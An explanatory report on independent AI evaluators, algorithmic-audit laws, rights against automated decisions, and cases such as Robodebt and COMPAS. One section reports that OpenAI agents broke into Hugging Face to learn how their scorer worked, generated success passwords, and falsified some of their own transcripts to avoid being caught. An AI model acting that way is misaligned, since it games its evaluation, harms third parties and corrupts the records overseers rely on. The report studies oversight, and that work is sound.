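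Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material could speed up other AI developers. For this report, it could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

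### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, the research group Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. It announced the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI chose the four organisations and agreed a scope with each. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR's rule against taking developers' money also applies to OpenAI. OpenAI also grants access voluntarily, so it could decline to renew it.

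Using four assessors makes the public less dependent on one group's judgement. But if one assessor studies a model's internals and another tests the monitoring, it may be nobody's job to examine the decision to release the model. Delays could also make the reports less useful. If a company releases a new model every two months, a report that is two months late will describe a model the company has already replaced.

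The terms have varied from one project to the next, even for the same evaluator.

| Project in 2026 | What the evaluator could see | The company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | Agents' messages and reasoning, with answers from staff | Could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms |
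| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Much of what Anthropic's risk staff see | No veto; redactions in agreed categories |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Depends on the agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

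A company's veto over publication can matter even when the company never uses it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is somewhat reassuring, but if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would never have seen it or the statement.

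Employees also need to know that they may speak to the evaluators, which Tomek Korbak's dismissal left in doubt at OpenAI.

### What METR learned about the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had invited outside investigators to its offices before it made these agreements. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days they spent there after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

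The investigators had evidence that no outsider could have collected, including more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after they asked how it had put the data together and pointed out that the data was incomplete. During the extra visits, they also corrected a mistake they had made, which was to take one agent's name for the name of a phase in the agents' project.

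Wijk and colleagues' most useful conclusion was that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. OpenAI had said that they were looking for the solutions to their test problems. Many of the agents had impossible problems, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the passwords that counted as proof of success. They held back from using them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although as far as the investigators knew, OpenAI had never built that check. To avoid being caught, the agents researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

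This matters to other developers because removing the answers from the internet would not have stopped agents that were looking for the scorer's code. Investigators depend on transcripts, so falsified ones are also a problem for them.

The amount of material limited the investigation. Three people on site for six days would each have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators had used the same model that was responsible for some of the misbehaviour, and thought this method would fail if models were really conspiring. That is a serious objection to relying on the method in future, although nothing in the report suggests that the analysing agents sabotaged the work. The data also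 lacked a small fraction of the investigated agents' communication, and the investigators could not explain why many of those agents stopped early on 12 July.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents during training. It excluded its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators therefore could not establish whether managers should have acted on the warnings that two employees had sent months before. They also could not vouch for OpenAI's account, which they did not see before publication. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the two reports came out on the same day, OpenAI's at 37 pages and the outside one at 91. Readers could easily have assumed that the outside report confirmed OpenAI's.

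Wijk and colleagues also worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. They admit that this worry affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

### What New York City's hiring audits achieved

A legal duty to undergo an audit would stop a company from refusing one. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, and must not have helped to build or use the tool. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

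The main calculation divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. For the hypothetical supermarket's older applicants, the ratio would be 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. However, the law requires these ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity, so the supermarket could publish a favorable audit even if its tool unfairly rejected older people.

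For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13. The low audit rate does not necessarily mean there was widespread noncompliance.

The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define as the tool's score being the only factor, counting for more than any other factor, or being able to overrule a human decision. An employer that gives equal weight to a score, an interview and a reference therefore has no duty to publish anything. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools and do not have to tell anyone what they decided. If all 391 employers were using covered tools, 95% of them were breaking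 the audit rule, but if only the 18 that published audits were, none was. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or is not covered by it, so Wright and colleagues recorded such cases as "null compliance" rather than as violations.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

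New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's telephone helpline also failed to direct 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the right department.

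The department relied on complaints from applicants, but applicants who weren't given the notice had no way of knowing that a tool had scored them, so they couldn't report that the notice was missing. A simple improvement would be to require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, explain why. Investigators could then check the explanations, and giving a false one would itself be a violation.

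### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois will probably avoid most of New York City's main problem, because its audits will apply to only a few large developers, most of which already publish safety frameworks. But a similar problem could arise with individual models if a company wrongly leaves one off its list of covered models and the auditor accepts the list. The auditor should check the company's computing records before accepting it.

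An audit also needs a standard, because an auditor has to decide whether a company met a requirement, whereas an evaluator can just measure what a model does. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* distinguished METR's work from auditing, explaining that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. If Illinois's auditors have only the companies' own frameworks as a standard, companies with vaguer frameworks will pass more easily.

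Illinois will also need people who can do the work. Several people spent a combined total of about 27 weeks on METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, which covered essentially one question. Ten questions of that size at each of five developers would keep nearly 30 specialists busy all year. The companies being audited compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more.

A yearly audit would still miss a great deal between visits. The Hugging Face attack, for example, lasted a few days, and an auditor arriving months later would have to rely on logs that the company had kept and its agents had not altered.

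### Government evaluators

A government evaluator does not need a developer's money, and it can see secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that a non-profit cannot. These advantages do not make it independent of politicians. The US centre that tests AI models is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

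The Associated Press reported the following month that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. According to the AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the job within days of getting it in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

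Critics fear that officials could alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The Associated Press's account of the reporting arrangement relies on two anonymous former officials and gives no example of a changed finding. It is easier to verify that the centre has stopped publishing its tests, and this does more damage, because outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished test was honest, suppressed or never done.

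US federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set national safety standards. Oversight of AI is weaker because developers choose whether to let the US centre test their models, and the centre has no comparable standards to enforce. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers, but it pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR also receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute. Governments therefore rely partly on the same specialists that companies let in, so a mistake by those specialists could affect both government evaluations and those that companies allow.

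### Whether admitted evaluators can stay independent

Critics of these arrangements worry about capture, in which evaluators come to serve the interests of the companies they examine, even without bribes. An evaluator that loses access loses the work that makes it valuable to donors and governments, and the investigators at OpenAI acknowledged that the future of such access had influenced them. Free use of models also creates dependence. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators that depend on a company financially or operationally, and few non-profits could easily replace a $400,000 gift of computing. The prospect of a job at an AI company may also influence evaluators. An adviser to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie report on SB 53 has since joined OpenAI.

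Evaluators defend themselves by saying that nobody else can see what matters, and their record supports this. In a May review of Anthropic's claims about the risks of automating AI research, METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator captured by the company would have had little reason to publish either finding. An evaluator without access could have criticised the survey if Anthropic had published it, but could not have compared the threshold with internal data.

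The record does not settle whether companies have captured their evaluators, because capture is more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask than to make them publish something false. The investigators at OpenAI were free to describe the agents' behaviour in embarrassing detail, but they had no mandate to examine how managers behaved. Evaluators who choose their own questions, or take them from a regulator, would be harder for companies to influence. A law could also require a company to give a public reason for ending an evaluator's access.

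Redaction is harder to solve, since some of the evidence would help competitors. On 27 November, the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not provide the unredacted version, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping the material from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping it from every public body. A government institute with secure facilities could read the full report, check the calculations and tell Parliament whether the evidence supports METR's estimate, without publishing any secrets.

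## What people can demand when an AI system decides about them

When an AI system refuses someone a loan, a job or a benefit, that person has rights, including a right to an explanation in Europe. People can use these rights to correct a mistake in their own file, but they are much less effective against a fault in the system itself. For example, the Dutch and Australian governments wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, and individual complaints failed to stop them for years.

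Suppose a bank in Vienna refuses someone a €5,000 loan. The bank lends only to applicants who score at least 620 points with a credit agency, and the agency's model gave this applicant 580. The agency's file includes an unpaid €300 bill that belongs to someone else. Two EU laws could help the applicant: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act.

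### Learning that a system was involved

Under the GDPR, a company must tell people when it makes a decision about them solely by automated means, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely closed off the argument that a loan refusal isn't automated if a bank's staff make it using a credit agency's score. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank that applies a fixed cut-off to the score almost certainly draws strongly on it.

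The AI Act's duty to give notice is broader. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows that deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, must inform people even if the system only helps a human decide. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

The Vienna applicant cannot rely on this duty yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, and the postponement became law in July 2026. The new date for these uses is 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as the reasons.

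Some systems will stay exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the act covers high-risk systems already on the market by that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, developers can keep selling new copies of an older, unchanged system. Lenders often update their credit models, so whether those models stay exempt will largely depend on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

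### What counts as an explanation

The leading case on explanations of automated decisions began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

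In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and why it produced its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because few people could use either to contest a decision.

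The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. The Vienna agency could tell the applicant, "Without the unpaid bill, your score would have been 630." That explanation is short, reveals no formula, and shows the applicant where the mistake is. But the agency could also truthfully say that another €4,000 of annual income would have secured the loan, and the applicant might then look for a better job without learning of the mistake. A company that can choose which difference to mention can therefore give an accurate explanation that leaves out the most useful fact. The applicant's best protection is to ask for a copy of the data, which Article 15 also guarantees.

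Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Companies therefore no longer have the final say on their own confidentiality claims, though the person may still have to trust a decision based on evidence they have not seen.

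CK had already won a final ruling in October 2019 that the agency had explained too little. Vienna's city council then refused to enforce it. The Court of Justice did not settle what the agency had to explain to her until February 2025, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long.

The AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the deployer what part a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of that decision were. The right covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output, which the GDPR may not cover. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so the Vienna applicant would probably still use the GDPR.

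The EU postponed part of the act but not Article 86, which has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and a deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until then.

The article also sets no deadline for an answer. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, proposes that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request and give reasons promptly when they refuse to explain one. BEUC also argues that an explanation must help people recognise breaches of the act, such as a lack of human oversight. Such explanations would make complaints much better informed, but the article's wording does not clearly require them.

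### Correcting the file and asking for a person

The Vienna applicant's rights are most effective at the next step, correcting the file. Under the GDPR, the applicant can make the agency correct it, and a receipt or an identity document may be enough to show that the bill belongs to someone else. Without the bill, the score rises to 630, which favours the loan under the bank's own rule. The AI Act has no equivalent right, although it requires deployers to ensure that input data they control is relevant and representative.

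If the file is accurate but the result still seems wrong, the applicant can ask for a person to look at it. Article 22 guarantees this, and the right to state one's case and contest the decision, when the company relies on a contract or on consent. When a law authorises the automated decision, as is often the case for public benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so a claimant's rights may vary between countries. The AI Act requires human oversight, but that requirement does not entitle anyone to have their own case reviewed.

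A review may achieve little if the reviewer sees only a score of 580 and a cut-off of 620. The best evidence of whether reviews are genuine would be how often reviewers change the result, but neither law requires companies to publish that figure.

### Complaining, and how many people do

An applicant who gets no satisfactory response from the bank or agency can seek compensation in court or complain to a data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs. Under the AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can also complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the system has never made a decision about them. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not guarantee the complainant a decision or a remedy.

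The EU's AI Office has an online form for such complaints, but the form covers only systems that the office alone supervises, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page. These are mainly systems built by the developer of the underlying model and systems inside the largest online platforms. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. The loan applicant would therefore complain to one national authority about a breach of the GDPR and possibly to another about a breach of the AI Act.

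There are no good figures for how many people demand explanations or human reviews of automated decisions, or how often they succeed. The Austrian privacy group noyb calculated in January 2025 that about 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities led to a fine. Fines are a poor measure of success, since a company may hand over the data once an authority asks.

American health insurance data give a better idea of how rarely people appeal. The research organisation KFF found that in 2023 patients appealed 11.7% of private Medicare plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. For every 1,000 refusals, patients made 117 appeals and about 96 succeeded. Patients probably had weaker grounds for appealing the other 883 on average, but if only a fifth of those refusals were wrong, about 177 mistakes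 went uncorrected. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI decisions in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. California's rules come from its privacy agency and apply from the same date to businesses that already use automated decision-making, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

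| | GDPR | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated, with significant effects | Based on high-risk systems, even if a human decides | Those that automated technology materially influences | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Notice | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, before the decision | Yes, before use |
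| Explanation | On request | On request | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | On request |
| Correction of data | Yes | No separate right | Yes | Yes, under existing privacy law |
| Human review | Yes, for decisions based on contract or consent | No individual right | In some cases | Opt-out, or human review in some cases |
| Where to complain | Data protection authority or court | Market surveillance authority | Attorney general | State privacy agency or attorney general |

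California's rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. This gives companies a reason to employ real reviewers. However, a company whose reviewers approve every score in ten seconds might claim the same exemption, and a rejected applicant would have trouble proving that the review was inadequate. Colorado's test is harder to avoid because the technology only has to materially influence the decision.

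Both states' rules leave large gaps. The employment law firm Littler notes that California's generally reach only medium-sized and large for-profit employers, so they would not help someone refused by a state benefits office. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that Colorado exempts many of the industries most likely to make such decisions, and points out that only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). If each missing explanation counted as a violation, a lender that left out 500 could owe $10 million, but only if the attorney general learned of the omissions.

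Colorado also gave up its most useful protection against bias. Its 2024 law would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but the new law drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Older discrimination laws still apply, and the law firm Akin notes that California extended its own to automated hiring decisions in October 2025. But Colorado now relies more on rejected people to notice discrimination that is hard for them to see.

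### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and later checked whether they had qualified. From 2013, it used a learned model to score applications by risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials were not told why an application had received a high score.

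The office used the model to choose whom to check, but human decisions and ordinary rules caused most of the harm. For a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill, the office could reclaim a whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Many of the harshest investigations did not involve the model, because a fraud team had targeted all the parents who used a particular childcare agency.

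Parents who appealed often could not find out what they had done wrong, and some received files with whole pages blacked out. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the practice of reclaiming everything, so even a parent with a good lawyer usually lost.

People discovered the pattern by comparing cases. A lawyer noticed that the office had stopped the benefits of many parents at one childcare agency at the same time. In 2017, the national ombudsman found that the office had treated 232 families too harshly. Journalists and two persistent members of parliament then obtained internal documents. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

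The state offered each victim at least €30,000. Almost 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The Dutch data protection authority also fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The GDPR exists to prevent this kind of breach, but the fine came about eight years after the office introduced the model.

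### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and no learned model. Between 2015 and 2019, it took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. The scheme would average this to A$500 for every fortnight, including those on benefits, and demand repayment. The student would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had closed years earlier.

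From 2017, some members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the scheme continued to send out demands. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, and the government did not appeal them to a higher level, where the results would have been public. When Madeleine Masterton challenged averaging in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule on the method.

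In November 2019, the government conceded in a second test case, brought by Deanna Amato, that her debt was unlawful. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government cancelled the debts, refunded the money and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

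A law limited to AI could miss a system like Robodebt. The EU AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not cover Robodebt's income averaging. The GDPR would, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data. California's definition includes rule-based scoring, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulation under California Consumer Privacy Act on automated decision-making technology*, but its rules don't apply to government agencies. The Dutch model, by contrast, was clearly a learned system, but Article 22 of the GDPR might not have applied because officials took the final decisions.

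### Why one decision does not reveal bias

A Dutch parent could see that the tax office had been harsh, but not that it had checked non-citizens more often than citizens. Similarly, a single rejection in the earlier hiring example was very weak evidence that the tool was biased against older people.

A good explanation can help reveal bias that depends on one obvious input. The 57-year-old applicant might learn that a more recent graduation date would have raised the score, and reasonably suspect age discrimination. An explanation helps much less if the model combines dozens of details that each slightly disadvantage the same group, because no single change would have altered the result.

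People can pool their cases to check whether a system treats groups differently, but they need many cases. Suppose a bank approves 60% of one group and 50% of another with similar finances. With 100 applicants from each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about seven percentage points, so a gap of ten would not prove much. With 1,000 from each, chance would typically produce a gap of only about two points. A support group for rejected applicants would also need the bank's records to calculate approval rates, because it would have no approved applicants among its members.

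### Group complaints

European law gives groups some ways to get those records. Non-profits can bring GDPR complaints on people's behalf, and organisations can complain under the AI Act in their own name. Since July 2026, consumer groups have also been able to bring collective lawsuits over breaches of the AI Act. These lawsuits should help people refused loans, but probably not job applicants or benefit claimants, who are not acting as consumers.

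The Dun & Bradstreet ruling could also help reveal bias. The expert in Vienna had wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's explanation. A court or authority can inspect protected data privately, so it could compare many people's scores without revealing them to the person who complained. But CK's case concerned one person's access to information, and an authority looking for bias would have to widen the investigation itself.

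Robodebt is good evidence for group action because the settlement reached people who had never complained. It is weaker evidence that such action pays well, since the first A$112 million would have averaged about A$260 each across all 433,000 people and arrived after most of them had already paid debts they did not owe. American job applicants are also trying collective lawsuits over hiring software.

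### Public registers of government algorithms

A register lists the systems that public bodies use, usually with their purpose, data and human oversight, so people can learn that a system exists without first receiving a bad decision. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. The Dutch government opened a national one in December 2022, and it had roughly 1,000 entries by 2025. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025.

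An honest entry could have exposed the Dutch model early, because the list of inputs would have included citizenship. It would have helped much less with Robodebt, because critics had publicly explained the flaw in income averaging by early 2017 and the government kept using it for almost three more years.

The AI Act will create an EU-wide database of high-risk systems, and public authorities must not use a high-risk system that is missing from it. Developers who claim that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must register it as well. The Commission had proposed removing that duty, but according to Cooley, the EU's legislators refused. Keeping the duty avoids a weakness of New York City's hiring audits, where outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

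The database will be less useful to the applicant in Vienna because private companies do not have to register the systems they use. Public bodies and banks that use high-risk systems for credit scoring must assess the effect on people's rights beforehand, but according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they have to send the results only to an authority. The public entries and these assessments describe a system before or as it enters use. They would be more informative if deployers later added the number of people the system had refused or flagged, broken down by group where the law allows, and the number of those decisions that a human had reversed.

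## Journalists, advocacy groups and local communities

Many public registers of algorithms are incomplete, and most companies don't have to list the systems they use. So journalists and campaigners often have to gather evidence themselves, with no more access than anyone else. They request records from public bodies, obtain leaked documents, collect cases from many people, and compare what a company promised with what it did.

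Records requests can produce complete data, but freedom of information laws generally cover only public bodies. Leaks can come from inside a company, although the source usually chooses which documents a reporter sees. Pooling cases can reveal a pattern, as it did in the Dutch childcare scandal. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the non-profit Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub has counted at least 11 cases in which American states used algorithms to help distribute benefits, often with troubling results. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

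### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

In 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica used public records to test COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, based partly on their answers to a questionnaire. ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, because officials there used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws.

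ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the sheriff's office supplied scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and used names and dates of birth to match them with criminal records. Misspelt names caused wrong matches in about 3.75% of a random sample of 400. They then took 7,214 people with two years of records, treated every score of 5 or more as "higher risk", and checked who had been arrested again.

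| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those not arrested again whom COMPAS had rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those arrested again whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica agreed that about 60% of people rated higher risk went on to commit new crimes, regardless of race. In a rejoinder described by the Crime and Justice Institute, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp analysed the same data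 and found no evidence of predictive bias by race.

ProPublica and Northpointe both had their figures roughly right. ProPublica looked at how many of the people who did not reoffend had received high scores, while Northpointe looked at how many of the people with high scores reoffended.

### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool generally cannot satisfy both sides when the two groups reoffend at different rates. The proof uses four quantities for each group:

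- *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, known as the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high risk.

They always obey this equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

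The equation comes from counting people. In a group of *N*, the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) reoffenders. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend, so a flag is equally reliable in both. In group A it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In group B it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is about 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend.

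A court could equalise the false positive rates by flagging 280 of group B's non-reoffenders instead of 120. If the tool still flagged 180 reoffenders in group B, only 39% of the people it flagged there would reoffend, so a high score would no longer indicate the same chance of reoffending in both groups. An adjustment can equalise all three measures only if the tool never wrongly flags anyone.

ProPublica had therefore exposed a choice of values that courts had been making without discussing it. If a high score keeps someone in jail, there is a good case for giving innocent people in each group the same risk of a wrongly high score. If it gets someone drug treatment or help finding work, missing a person who needs help may be the worse mistake. Judges also have good reason to want a score of 7 to mean the same for every defendant. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept,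 not a statistical one, and thinks balancing the error rates is desirable for some uses, even if it means giving up predictive parity.

Some criticisms of COMPAS hold despite the proof. The program correctly ranked a defendant who reoffended above one who did not about 64% of the time, and a more accurate tool could make fewer mistakes about both Black and white defendants. ProPublica also had to use new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference in reoffending rates, and a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating Black defendants' risk of committing crimes relative to white defendants'.

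ProPublica published its data, so other people could find its mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year datasets. This inflated the reoffending rates but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that made the story famous. Outsiders could not check Northpointe's formula for the scores in the same way, because the company kept it secret.

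### Inside Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Lighthouse Reports, a European non-profit newsroom, filed more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries to examine the inner workings of a government model (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). It appealed in almost all of them and faced fees in some. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over the model itself.

Rotterdam had used the model since 2017 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. In an average year, officials investigated the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores. Some investigators visited homes, where they reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. The model used 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

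Braun, Constantaras and colleagues recount in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that Rotterdam gave them the code first and the model only after months of negotiation. The city refused to supply the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. The reporters found the real data, without names, in the code behind the charts. Rotterdam confirmed that it had released the data by accident. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming, so other journalists can't rely on repeating this success.

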